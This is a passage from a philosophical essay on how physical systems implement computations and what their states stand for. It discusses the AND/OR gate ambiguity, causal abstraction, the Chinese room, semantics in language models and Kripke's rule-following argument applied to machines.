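An encoding also groups physical states. For example, an engineer might treat 4.8 and 5.1 volts on a wire as the same digit. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that the mechanism itself can fix this grouping, even though the labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary. On his mechanistic account, as Ma and Kanai summarise it, a computing system is a functional mechanism that manipulates digits according to rules, and something counts as a digit because of how the mechanism processes it.

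Suppose a circuit connects two inputs to a common point through equal resistors. The voltage at that point is the average of the inputs, so it is 0 volts if both inputs are at 0, 5 if both are at 5, and 2.5 if one is at 0 and the other at 5. If higher voltages are read as 1, the circuit computes AND when 2.5 volts counts as 0, and OR when it counts as 1. Now suppose the common point drives a switch. If the switch turns on at 2 volts, it responds to 2.5 volts as it does to 5, so the circuit computes OR. If it turns on at 3 volts, the circuit computes AND. An engineer can find out which function the circuit computes by testing the switch.

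Piccinini's account excludes the rock, because the rock is not a mechanism whose function is to process digits. It also excludes groupings that make no difference to how the mechanism works. But it allows the names of the two digits to be exchanged, so the original gate remains ambiguous. Müller (2014) takes a similar position in *Pancomputationalism*. He thinks that one can identify digital states without reference to an observer, but that a single physical process may still carry out two different computations.

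Bishop and Nasuto object that the mechanistic account only restricts the observer's choices. The observer still decides where the system ends, what counts as input and output, and which states to treat as the same. They cite the AND/OR gate as proof, but that example shows only that the observer can choose how to label the states. The resistor circuit supports them better. Without the switch, the resistors produce three voltages, and nothing in the resistors determines whether the middle one counts as high or low. That depends on whether the observer includes the switch in the system.

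### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues replace these informal conditions with a mathematical one. They describe both the physical system and the computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables or sets it to a constant. Running the model means applying the rules until every variable has a value. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, as when an engineer holds a wire at 5 volts regardless of what the rest of the circuit does.

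Let L be the detailed model and H the simpler one. Each variable X in H gets its own group of variables in L, and no two groups overlap. A map π_X translates the values of that group into values of X. L may contain variables that belong to no group. The maps together give a function τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a constructive abstraction of L if

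τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the maps cover, where Lᵢ is L after the intervention. In other words, one can intervene on the detailed system, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model, and both must give the same answer.

For the two-input gate, L has three variables, one for each wire. An engineer can leave each wire alone, hold it at 0 volts or hold it at 5, which makes 27 combinations. If she holds input 1 at 5 volts and input 2 at 0, the output is 0 volts. With 5 volts as 1, the wires translate to 1, 0 and 0, and the AND model also gives 0 for inputs 1 and 0. With 5 volts as 0, they translate to 0, 1 and 1, and the OR model also gives 1 for inputs 0 and 1. If she also holds the output at 5 volts while both inputs are at 0, the translated intervention fixes the AND model's output at 1 and the OR model's at 0. Both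 models match the gate in all 27 combinations under their respective translations. An exclusive-or model fails with 5 volts as 1, because holding both inputs at 5 volts produces a 1 where exclusive or gives 0.

Causal abstraction cannot resolve the AND/OR ambiguity, because both sides of the equation still agree if we rename the values in L's translation and rewrite the rules of H to match.

The condition does separate systems that compute the same function in different ways. Geiger and colleagues use a psychology task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One circuit for this task has binary inputs A₁ to A₄. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ equals A₂, sets B₂ to 1 if A₃ equals A₄, and outputs 1 if B₁ equals B₂. Another circuit also compares the first pair, in a variable D₁, but does not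 use the result. It computes the answer directly from all four inputs in a variable D₂ and copies D₂ to the output.

The two circuits produce the same output for all sixteen inputs. But intervening on B₁ changes the first circuit's output, while intervening on D₁ never changes the second's. The first circuit is not a constructive abstraction of the second, because that would require the second to have two separate intermediate variables that both influence the output, and it has only one.

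### Triviality again

Constructive abstraction is too strict for neural networks, which often spread a piece of information over many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the analyst redescribe the detailed system with new variables before grouping them, if the old and new descriptions correspond one to one. They call this redescription a translation, and say that a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system.

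Translation makes the second equality circuit an implementation of the first by replacing D₂ with a variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. In an ordinary run, this variable always has the value that B₂ would have. But the corresponding interventions are odd. To force B₁ to 1, the analyst has to set D₁ to 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it only compares A₃ with A₄.

Whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on which translations are permitted. Geiger and colleagues report a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) for the case where any translation is allowed. Roughly, if a network solves a task, is large enough and has layers that preserve nearly all the information they receive, then it implements every algorithm for that task. This triviality result is stronger than Putnam's because the mappings hold under intervention and for all inputs, requirements that were supposed to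 exclude artificial cases. The translations are extremely complicated, and Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding them in experiments even though they had proved that they exist.

Geiger and colleagues accept the result. Each such mapping lets someone, in principle, control the network in terms of the algorithm, which is all they require for implementation. They add that an implementation need not be a good explanation. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces, the hypothesis that the child compares the results of the two comparisons predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. A contrived translation that fits only the known cases supports no such prediction. They expect a translation to support predictions if it picks out variables that the system uses. In a network trained on the pairs task, rotating the state space of a group of units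 in one layer was enough to find the algorithm. But they expect other cases to need more complicated translations, and they think the right limits on translation may differ between kinds of system and task.

The choice of algorithm therefore depends partly on what the analyst wants to predict. Whether a translation predicts the system's behaviour on new inputs is a matter of fact, so the choice is not arbitrary. But even a complete record of a network's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, under every possible intervention, may not determine which algorithm best explains that behaviour.

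### Systems that nobody built

We can ask the engineer who designed a processor which encoding she used. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call systems like this constructed computers. The designer chooses a decoding map, which takes physical states to logical variables, before the machine starts. For a non-constructed computer, such as a brain, a cell or an ant colony, the scientist has to infer or impose the map.

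They sketch a proof that one system can perform infinitely many computations. The proof uses a universal machine, which takes a description of any program p and an input x and computes what p would return for x. If a natural system works like such a machine under some decoding, it also computes a particular program p under another decoding, which considers only the starting states that encode p and reads each of them as the input x alone. Choosing a different program gives a different decoding and a different computation, while the system's dynamics stay the same.

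This proof is less damaging than Putnam's argument. Each decoding works for every input on which its program halts, and different programs use different starting states, so they do not compete, just as a laptop's chess program and spreadsheet do not. The proof also compares only starting and finishing states, not the steps between them. However, Wolpert and Korbel say that many computations usually fit even a system that is not universal, and they concede that the question of which one is "the" computation may be ill-posed. Their framework is meant to identify all the computations that a system implements.

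An engineer's encoding lets people know which of the available readings she intended, but it doesn't physically constrain the processor. Wolpert and Korbel imagine that humanity finds an alien computer and its manual. People could learn the right decoding from the manual even though no human built the machine, but deleting the manual would not change the circuits.

### Whether computation needs a mapmaker

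In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Google DeepMind researcher Lerchner (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the freedom to choose an encoding. He claims that computation exists only where a conscious agent, whom he calls a mapmaker, has divided continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. He infers that running a program cannot produce consciousness, because computation already requires a conscious agent.

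Lerchner grants that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage without anyone's help, which he calls discretisation. But turning stable voltages into symbols requires a further step, alphabetisation, in which someone (the mapmaker) treats many slightly different physical states as one item from a finite alphabet. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change that makes no difference to the computation, and Lerchner attributes this to the mapmaker's decision to count the two voltages as the same.

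One objection to Piccinini uses an imagined device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the sequence could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices or, if it is divided into symbols differently, noise. The voltages alone don't determine which mapping is correct.

The example combines several kinds of ambiguity. Whether the numbers are notes or prices is a question about meaning facts, as it was with the routine's temperatures and bills, and the computation can be the same in both cases. The backward reading needs a list like the rock's, which pairs the states of one sequence with the desired notes and may not work for any other. The reading as noise changes which voltages are grouped together, and the resistor circuit shows that other components can settle the grouping. If its switch turns on at 3 volts, it stays off at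 both 2.0 and 2.1 volts, whether or not anyone has decided to group those voltages together.

In a related reply, Ma and Kanai argue that the labels people give to a system's states are arbitrary, but the division of the system into states and variables is not. Unlike a label, a division can be wrong about the system, because it implies effects that may fail to appear when someone intervenes. For example, if a circuit's switch turns on at 2 volts, someone who groups 2.5 volts with 0 will wrongly predict that the switch stays off at 2.5 volts. Ma and Kanai agree that a scientist has to choose variables before investigating, but deny that her choice creates the causal structure she finds.

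They propose intrinsic computational functionalism, the view that if consciousness is computational, it depends on computational structure that a system has regardless of how its states are labeled. This structure must meet two requirements. First, it must stay the same when someone renames the system's states without changing its dynamics. Second, it must consist of variables that constrain one another in ways that intervening on them would reveal. The second requirement excludes a lookup table, which only stores an output for each input, and a recording, which plays on unchanged when someone alters one of its intermediate states.

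"Computes AND" fails the renaming requirement, so it is not an intrinsic fact about the gate on this account. The gate's intrinsic property is the pattern common to all eight readings, in which one combination of inputs gives a different output from the other three. Ma and Kanai thus accept the example that Bishop and Nasuto rely on, but deny that it extends to the underlying causal pattern.

The independence they claim is conditional, as they acknowledge. The investigator must first fix the system's boundary, its variables, the permitted interventions and a criterion for choosing the level of detail. One candidate criterion is to choose the level at which intervening on the present state is most informative about the next state. Another, from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, is to choose the level at which the system's causal power over itself is greatest. These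 criteria can lead to different levels for the same system, so two investigators who agree on every voltage and ignore all labels could still disagree about which computation it performs.

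## What a program's values stand for

Two investigators who use the same encoding and level of detail can agree that the routine returns 68 when given 20, but still disagree about whether 68 is a temperature or a bill. There is a short argument that no calculation from the mechanical facts could settle the disagreement.

### The argument from identical copies

Put one copy of the routine in a weather station and another in a warehouse's billing terminal.

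1. The two copies can share all their mechanical facts.
2. The values in the first copy can stand for temperatures while the values in the second stand for quantities and sums of money.
3. A function gives one output for one input.
4. Therefore, no function of the mechanical facts alone returns the meaning facts for every program.

Let M(p) be the mechanical facts about a copy p, and let S(p) be what its values stand for. Suppose some function F gave S(p) = F(M(p)) for every p. By the first premise, M(w) = M(b) for the weather station's copy w and the billing copy b. Then S(w) = F(M(w)) = F(M(b)) = S(b), which contradicts the second premise. Adding the behavioural facts to M would not remove the contradiction, because the two copies also share an encoding and therefore compute the same function.

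Philosophers have long used cases in which the same computation stands for different things. Rapaport recounts Jerry Fodor's example of two computers whose internal processes match step by step, although one simulates the Six Day War and the other plays chess. Real programs sometimes come close to this. One method for analysing X-ray diffraction data also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

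Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as part of the machine. It holds for the processors, which can be identical, but not for the whole devices, because the weather station also has a temperature sensor and the billing terminal has a keyboard. The processors would normally receive different inputs, since an afternoon's temperatures might be 21, 21 and 20 while the orders are for 4, 300 and 12 units, though the inputs could happen to coincide for a day. Even when the inputs differ, the premise holds for the processors because the complete table of states and transitions covers every possible input and is the same for both.

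One could reject the second premise by saying that what a state stands for depends only on the state itself. *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down* (Bozşahin, 2018) describes narrow content roughly as an object's current state, and broad content as that state plus its causal history. Identical copies therefore have the same narrow content by definition. But the narrow content of register A would have to be something that temperatures and bills have in common, such as "1.8 times the input, plus 32", so it would not determine whether the register stands for a temperature or a bill.

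The argument therefore concerns broad content, as does Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Two people with matching thoughts, one on each planet, would mean different liquids by "water".

The third premise is part of the definition of a function, but F could return a list of all the readings that fit instead of a single answer. Also, one pair of copies rules out only a function that is right about every program. A navigation program that stores 100,000 road segments has far fewer plausible second readings than the routine does. Whether it has any depends on what makes a value stand for one thing instead of another.

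### The maker's or user's intention

People usually find out what an artefact's symbols stand for by asking its makers or users. The weather station's engineers meant register A to hold degrees, and the warehouse's clerks use it for money. This explains how identical copies can differ in what their symbols stand for, and few people would dispute it for ordinary computers. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, argues that content is essential to determining which computation a system performs, but he agrees that the content of a desktop computer's symbols depends on observers. A chess program's states represent chess positions because people interpret them that way, and people could have interpreted them very differently.

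But a program's makers and users can disagree about what a value stands for. Suppose the warehouse bought surplus thermometer chips, so that the clerks use a number to mean money when the chip's designers meant it as degrees. Other values have no intended meaning. Training a neural network sets billions of numbers without anyone deciding what each should stand for.

Intentions also need explaining, because an engineer's intention is itself about temperature. If every intention needed a further one to make it about something, the explanation would never end, so some states must be about things without anyone intending it. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", and they call this kind original intentionality. A thermometer display has only derived intentionality, which it gets from people.

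### Causal history and selection

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to explain original intentionality by the history of a state. For Dretske, a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. A state can acquire this function through learning, when it comes to control some behaviour because it indicates the condition. For Millikan, what a state represents depends on the systems that use it, which selection preserved because they did a certain job. The state represents whatever had to be true in the past for those systems to do that job.

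Suppose a heating controller runs the routine and turns on the boiler whenever register A falls below 64. An automatic process produced the controller by making random changes to programs and copying those that kept rooms warm. The controller kept rooms warm only when register A matched the room's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, so on Millikan's account the register stands for that temperature, although nobody intended it to. In the billing copy, the register stands for something else because that copy has a different history.

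Natural selection could give content to living things in the same way. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett credits Darwin's theory with joining the world of physics to that of meaning and purpose.

A controller's history can support more than one reading of what its register stands for. The controller tracked the room's temperature through the electrical resistance of its sensor, so past values of register A matched the resistance as reliably as they matched the temperature. Millikan can reply that the resistance is irrelevant to the boiler's job, because people are comfortable when the room is warm, whatever the sensor's resistance. A harder case is a controller that forms by chance and has no history, but is identical, atom for atom, to the selected one. On Millikan's account, its register stands for nothing, even though the controller heats a room just as well.

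Dennett uses a drinks machine to show how function can change. The machine enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. Its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin with the same shape and weight produces the same state. If the new owners chose the machine because it recognises the local coin, detecting that coin is now the state's function. Dennett doesn't think there is any further fact about what the state really means.

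If content depends on history, it seems to play no part in what a machine does next, because the two copies of the routine behave identically whatever their values stand for. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske reports that the prevailing view among materialists is that even if a physical event has a meaning, the meaning doesn't help explain the event's effects. He answered that history explains why the system is wired as it is. In the heating controller, the register's link with temperature explains why a low value turns on the boiler.

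### Structure and Newman's objection

Another approach is to look for a match between relations inside the system and relations in the world. Shagrir thinks such matches explain why it is useful to treat the brain as a computer. A brain can locate an object relative to the head by combining the object's position relative to the gaze with the direction of the eyes. If the eyes point 20 degrees to the right and the object is 10 degrees to the right of the gaze, the object is 30 degrees to the right of the head. According to Shagrir, a computational theory explains how the brain does this because mathematical relations among the brain's electrical signals correspond to relations among the positions.

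But this does not explain what makes the signals stand for positions. In Shagrir's example, researchers used recordings from monkeys looking at different points to label some cells "eye-position cells" before the computational model existed. A purely structural theory would have to determine what the signals stand for from the pattern alone, without such labels.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for this idea in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a program stores three tokens, p, q and r, and a list of ordered pairs: (p, q), (q, r) and (p, r). The programmer meant the tokens to stand for three hills, and each pair to record that the first hill is lower than the second. But we can also define a relation R that holds only from a teaspoon to the Moon, from the Moon to Lisbon and from the teaspoon to Lisbon. If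 p stands for the teaspoon, q for the Moon and r for Lisbon, the stored pairs match R exactly.

One can do the same with any three objects and any of the six ways to assign the tokens to them. So "the program's structure matches something in the world" is true as long as the world contains three things. Adding tokens and pairs doesn't rule out such matches, because one can always define another relation to fit them.

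We can exclude R by accepting only relations that exist apart from such a list, like being lower than or being heavier than. But three kettles of different weights still fit as well as the three hills. Numbers narrow the choice further. If the program stores 3, 4 and 5 for its three pairs, and we know that these are the distances in kilometres between three particular towns, then only one of the six assignments can be right. But we can't work out from the numbers alone that they are distances, or which towns they are between.

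Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers Newman's objection by arguing that matches between a language model and the world are not trivial, because the measure of similarity inside the model is fixed. He adds that the objection does not apply to world models, which he defines as graphs whose relations people can interpret. But fixing the measure inside the model still leaves Newman free to choose the relation in the world, so someone has to fix that relation as well. And a graph with interpretable relations already includes some of the meaning that the structure was supposed to supply.

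The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose account Søgaard also uses, gives a better reply. He requires that the system be sensitive to the relation among its internal states and that the corresponding relation in the world matter for what the system does. The match must also directly explain why the system succeeds. For a program that plans walks in the hills, "lower than" meets these conditions and R does not. But the conditions depend on what the program does and where it operates, so structure alone no longer determines content. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that they also make content depend on which explanation we find simplest.

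### Readings that make sense

One can ask which interpretation of a program's values makes sense, rather than what produced them. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) describes a computer as an automatic formal system, a device that moves tokens according to rules without regard to what the tokens mean. He imagines a machine that prints strings of fifteen familiar symbols, the ten digits and five arithmetical signs. The strings are gibberish under the usual interpretation, but other interpretations give the symbols new meanings. Here are three of the strings under two of these other interpretations.

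| Output | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| + 1 − 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

There are about 1.3 trillion ways to assign the fifteen meanings to the fifteen symbols. Nothing in the tokens themselves makes one assignment better than another, but very few assignments make all the outputs true, and we can use one that does to predict new outputs. For example, suppose the machine has printed "7 4 0 1" and one token is still to come. Under the true reading, this means "9 − 6 =", so the last token must be ×, which stands for three.

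If a system starts from truths and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, everything it prints will be true, even though it only follows rules about the shapes of symbols. Haugeland calls such a system a semantic engine, a term he takes from Dennett. More generally, a semantic engine is an automatic formal system that consistently makes sense under an interpretation.

The routine makes sense both as a temperature converter and as a price calculator. Outside mathematics, Haugeland says a system should draw reasonable inferences, give relevant answers, and make reports that fit what is in front of its sensors, as well as produce true outputs. If a token always appears when a rabbit runs by, we should not translate it as "a flaming giraffe". By this standard, the temperature interpretation is better at the weather station, where the value rises when the sun comes out. But the standard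 depends on facts about the program's surroundings, and Haugeland admits that there is no satisfactory account of what making sense is.

Dennett develops this approach into a theory of what it is to have beliefs and desires. On his view, a system has them if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He calls this taking the intentional stance. Jonathan Bennett notes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that critics have attacked Dennett's suggestion that we are free to take the stance or not. But the stance's predictions succeed or fail regardless of what we choose. If two interpretations predict equally well, Dennett accepts that neither is uniquely correct.

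### The Chinese room

Searle thinks no interpretation of this kind could give a program understanding. In *Can Computers Think?*, he imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which ones to pass back, going by shape alone. The people outside call the symbols they send him "questions," and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand any Chinese. He has everything a computer has when it runs the same program, so he concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding.

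The story illustrates a general argument about programs. Formal structure, or syntax, completely defines a program. Minds have semantic contents, that is, thoughts about things. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The argument from identical copies supports part of this. If the same symbol manipulation can be about temperature in one place and money in another, it doesn't determine what the symbols are about. But facts outside the processor may still make the copies' values stand for something, though Searle denies that such facts would give the room any understanding.

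Some critics answer that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rule book and baskets does. Searle replies that the system has no more means of getting from syntax to meaning than the man has. Others suggest putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle imagines himself inside the robot's head, handling symbols without knowing that some of them come from the cameras. If a hamburger in front of the robot causes a certain symbol to arrive, he still doesn't know what the symbol means.

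In this reply, Searle assumes that a causal link can give a symbol meaning only if someone knows about the link. Millikan and Dretske reject this assumption, since on their theories a state can stand for a condition even if nobody knows the history that makes it do so. Searle's reply is stronger as a claim about understanding, because it is odd to say that somebody understands a word but has no idea what it means. So the robot's symbols could stand for hamburgers even if nothing in the robot understands them.

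Bozşahin rejects Searle's description of computers as purely syntactic because a Turing machine has to read, write and move, which are actions rather than symbols. He is right that a running program does things that a printed one doesn't. But the weather station and the billing terminal perform the same actions, so we can't tell from the actions which of them is about temperature. Bozşahin himself says that a Turing machine's symbols provide only an opportunity to study reference, and that studying it requires an empirical theory of content.

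Rapaport holds that syntax is sufficient for semantics. In "Semantics as Syntax" (American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), he defines syntax as the study of the properties and relations within one set of objects, and semantics as the study of the relations between two sets. If we combine the symbols and the things that give them meaning into one set, the links between them become relations within that set, so they count as syntax by his definition.

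Rapaport applies this to the hamburger. When a person sees one, some neurons fire for the sight of it and others for the word. Both groups belong to one system, so the brain can link the word to the sight internally. He thinks a computer could do the same with its internal representations. He adds that people often explain one set of symbols with another, which they may explain with a third. The chain has to end somewhere, and he thinks it ends with symbols we have simply got used to handling.

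The mathematical step is correct, because any relation between two sets is also a relation within their union. But if T contains actual hamburgers, then U extends beyond the machine, and facts about U are not mechanical facts about the machine. If T contains only internal images of hamburgers, all of U can fit inside the machine, but we still have to explain what makes those images stand for hamburgers. Even if the routine had a second register for the sensor's readings, linked to register A, an identical copy in the warehouse could still use both registers for money. Rapaport allows for this by distinguishing several kinds of meaning, some in the head and others that are links to the outside world.

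### The same dispute about language models

A language model learns from text, usually by predicting the next word. Søgaard identifies five positions on whether such models have semantics. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which relates pieces of text to each other, from referential semantics, which relates words to the world.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
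| Syntax only | no | no |
| Relations among texts only | yes | no |
| Structural match | yes | yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the world's |
| Communicative chains | yes | yes, because the model's words come from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | yes | only after people have given the model feedback in conversation |

The evidence for structural matching comes from experiments on vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. The similarities among English word vectors resemble those among the vectors for other languages, so researchers can match words with their translations without a dictionary. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among words. But both sets of vectors come from text, and the match might show only that people who speak different languages write about similar things in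 similar patterns. Matches with image models and brain recordings are better evidence, since images and brain recordings don't come from text. Even so, Søgaard claims only what he calls weak referential semantics, which links words to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots, not the language models they are built from, understand language. Suppose a company tunes a language model for conversation, but the model is already so good that the tuning changes nothing. On this view, the chatbot would understand language and the original model would not, even though their parameters are identical. If people then copied both, whether a copy understood language would depend on which of the two it came from, which Søgaard calls absurd.

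The weather station and the billing terminal also differ only in their history and surroundings, but their case doesn't seem absurd. The difference may be that Søgaard's case is about understanding, which one might expect identical systems to share, while the routine's case is about what values stand for. If so, two identical language models could understand equally well even if the same name referred to one person in the first model and a different person in the second.

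Søgaard has another argument against relying on history alone. Two models with the same training data but different random starting values both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One associates "door" with "slams", and the other associates it with "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, even though both are connected in the same way to the people who wrote the data.

He therefore favours a sixth position, on which internal structure and outside factors both contribute. For example, structure might fix what colour words refer to, while communicative chains fix what proper names refer to. But if chains fix the reference of names, identical models with different histories can refer to different people. His view would then have a milder version of the consequence he calls absurd in the chatbot case.

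### Adding history, surroundings and use

The argument from identical copies covers only the mechanical facts. Rapaport suggests a way to widen them when he compares Twin Earth with a recipe for hollandaise sauce, which might work on Earth and fail on the Moon. We can say that the same recipe has two results, or we can count the location as part of the input, so that different inputs have different results.

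Likewise, let H(p) be the facts about the history, surroundings and use of a copy p of the routine. The weather station and the billing terminal share M but differ in H, so they don't rule out a function G with S(p) = G(M(p), H(p)). To rule out G, we would need two copies that match in both M and H but stand for different things. Failing to find such a pair doesn't prove that G exists, and the theories of content disagree about whether it does.

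| What fixes the content | Can identical processors differ in content? | Is content determined once H is included? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's or user's intention | yes | yes, if H includes the intentions and says whose count |
| Selected function | yes | yes, if the history favours one condition over its rivals |
| Structure alone | no, both fit the same candidates | no, because many candidates remain |
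| Successful interpretation | yes, if the surroundings differ | only if one interpretation does better than all others |

Searle's answer does not fit neatly into the table. He thinks that brain processes entirely cause mental processes, and that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person could presumably think. So a complete physical description would include whatever produces thought, but a description of the program would not.

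On the intention theory, H has to specify what people had in mind, which is already a fact about meaning. Explaining meaning without assuming it would require describing the engineers in physical terms and showing that this description determines what they were thinking about. W. V. O. Quine argued that several incompatible translations of people's words would fit all the facts about their behaviour. Dennett holds a similar view about thoughts, and Bennett remarks that anyone who disagrees with Dennett about this will also disagree with Quine.

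Even if H determines meaning, people might not be able to deduce the meaning from H. An analyst studying the heating controller could discover that the selection process copied the program because it kept rooms warm, and that the program kept rooms warm only when register A matched the temperature. To conclude that the register stands for the temperature, she also needs a principle such as "a state stands for the condition that its users needed in order to succeed". Anyone who understands "stands for" may already know the right principle, in which case she could deduce the meaning by thinking hard enough. Or the principle may have to be discovered by experiment or observation, as people discovered that water is H₂O. Then the physical facts could determine the meaning even though nobody could deduce it from them by thought alone.

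In easy cases people apply some such principle without noticing. Nobody who knew the full history of an ordinary thermometer would hesitate over what its display stands for. The surplus chips in the warehouse are a harder case. Suppose the analyst has the design notes, every order the factory received and every bill the clerks sent. If the maker's intention decides the matter, register A holds degrees. If the user's intention does, it holds money. If selection does, it holds degrees in the first batch, which the factory made for thermometers, and money in any later batch made because warehouses keep ordering. She can deduce each of these answers from the same records, but only after choosing a principle, which she can't deduce from the records.

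## What makes an output a mistake

Even if we knew what register A stands for, we would still not know which of its values are wrong. The routine returns 69 for an input of 21, which is a bug in a thermometer that promises the nearest whole degree but the correct bill in a shop that drops fractions. The standard can differ even between thermometers. Another maker might promise the last whole degree reached, as people do with their ages, and then 69 is correct.

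In every case, register A goes from 21 to 189, then to 37 and then to 69. Dividing 189 by 5 gives 37.8, and the routine drops the fraction, but nothing in the register makes that loss a fault. The routine is wrong by the nearest-degree standard whenever x leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 on division by five, which is two inputs in every five, but none of these outputs is wrong by the shop's standard. A programmer could repair the thermometer by adding 2 just before the division, which turns 189 into 191 and the output into 70, but the same change would make the shop overcharge on two orders in five.

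### Plus and quus

The standard for mistakes is hard to find in the machine itself. We could call an output a mistake if it differs from the value of the function the machine computes, but it is hard to say which function that is without already knowing which outputs are mistakes. Saul Kripke raised this problem for people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later work.

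The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the argument. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. When somebody asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, which Kripke defines as

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier answers fit both functions. The sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and that 68 plus 57 is 125. He asks what fact about her made it true that she meant addition and therefore ought to answer 125.

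A natural reply is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. On this dispositional theory, the answers a person would give determine which function she means. The sceptic objects that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in during her lifetime. Her dispositions therefore also fit a function that equals the sum for manageable numbers and 5 for the rest. She might also make systematic mistakes. If she is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, the theory implies that she means something other than addition, rather than that she is adding badly. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections come down to one, which is that a disposition concerns what she will say, while meaning addition bears on what she ought to say.

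For the input 477,218,589, the product 9x is 4,294,967,301, which is too large for 32 cells. The register keeps only the excess over 2³², which is 5, so the routine returns 33. If the routine should compute ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 for all whole numbers, the right answer is 858,993,492. But 33 is correct for another function, similar to quus, that discards multiples of 2³² from the product. The processor is disposed to return 33 whichever function its makers had in mind.

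### Machines and their breakdowns

Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the lecture from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program. A functionalist has to say what makes a physical process count as multiplying, but no physical device gives the product of every pair of numbers, because its memory is limited. An abstract program can cover every pair, but a device that runs it will sometimes malfunction and will eventually wear out. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product for inputs below some N and zero otherwise. N exceeds the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so nobody will ever give the device an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ.

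Breakdowns make the problem worse. Suppose the processor overheats and one cell of register A drops to a low voltage just after the last instruction, so an input of 20 gives 64 instead of 68. A full physical description of the processor includes this behavior at high temperatures. If the correct output is whatever the device is disposed to produce, then 64 is correct for a hot processor.

We would normally say that the hot processor malfunctioned. Burgess takes Kripke's central point to be that malfunctioning is not a physical property, because a thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it should. Physics may be able to settle whether a device malfunctions as an implementation of a particular program. The overheated processor works perfectly as an implementation of a program that returns 68 for 20 when cool and 64 when hot.

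Dispositionalists reply that dispositions concern ideal conditions. A glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck in suitable circumstances, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a device computes f if it would return f(x) for every x under ideal conditions. Kripke's sceptic asks how to describe these conditions. "When nothing malfunctions" and "when she succeeds in carrying out her intention to add" both assume the standard that the theory should explain, which makes the theory circular. A purely physical description avoids the circle, but for a person it would have to include a brain with enough extra matter to handle enormous numbers. Nobody knows what someone with such a brain would do, and she might go insane.

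The physical description is easier to give for a processor than for a brain. A data sheet can list a range of temperatures and voltages in which the cell never drops out, without mentioning any purpose, but engineers choose that range because the chip does what they want inside it. Staying within the range also doesn't prevent the overflow on the input 477,218,589, since a cool processor returns 33 every time. A processor with wider registers would return 858,993,492, but treating it as the ideal version assumes that the overflow is a defect, and some programs that generate pseudo-random numbers rely on overflow.

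Some dispute that the circle is unavoidable. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual definition of physical computation survives Kripke's criticisms and need not become circular. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis hold that some distinctions exist in nature independently of human interests. Burgess, who finds this view unbelievable, compares such distinctions to the planes along which a crystal splits even if the jeweller's taps are slightly off. Unlike nultiplication, multiplication would be such a plane.

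Even if Lewis's followers are right, they have only identified the function the device computes. Nobody doubts that the thermometer's routine computes ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 at 21, and it does so without malfunctioning, but its output is still wrong because the maker promised something else. The standard for a mistake has to come from outside the device's dispositions. For an ordinary machine, Burgess finds it in the designers' intentions, which a device that fell from the sky would lack. On theories of selected function, it comes from the device's history. In the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, it comes from other people, since we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough.

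### What a proof of correctness proves

Programmers can write the standard down as a specification and try to prove that the program meets it, which is the business of program verification. The shop's specification might require that, for every x from 0 to 477,218,588, the result r satisfies

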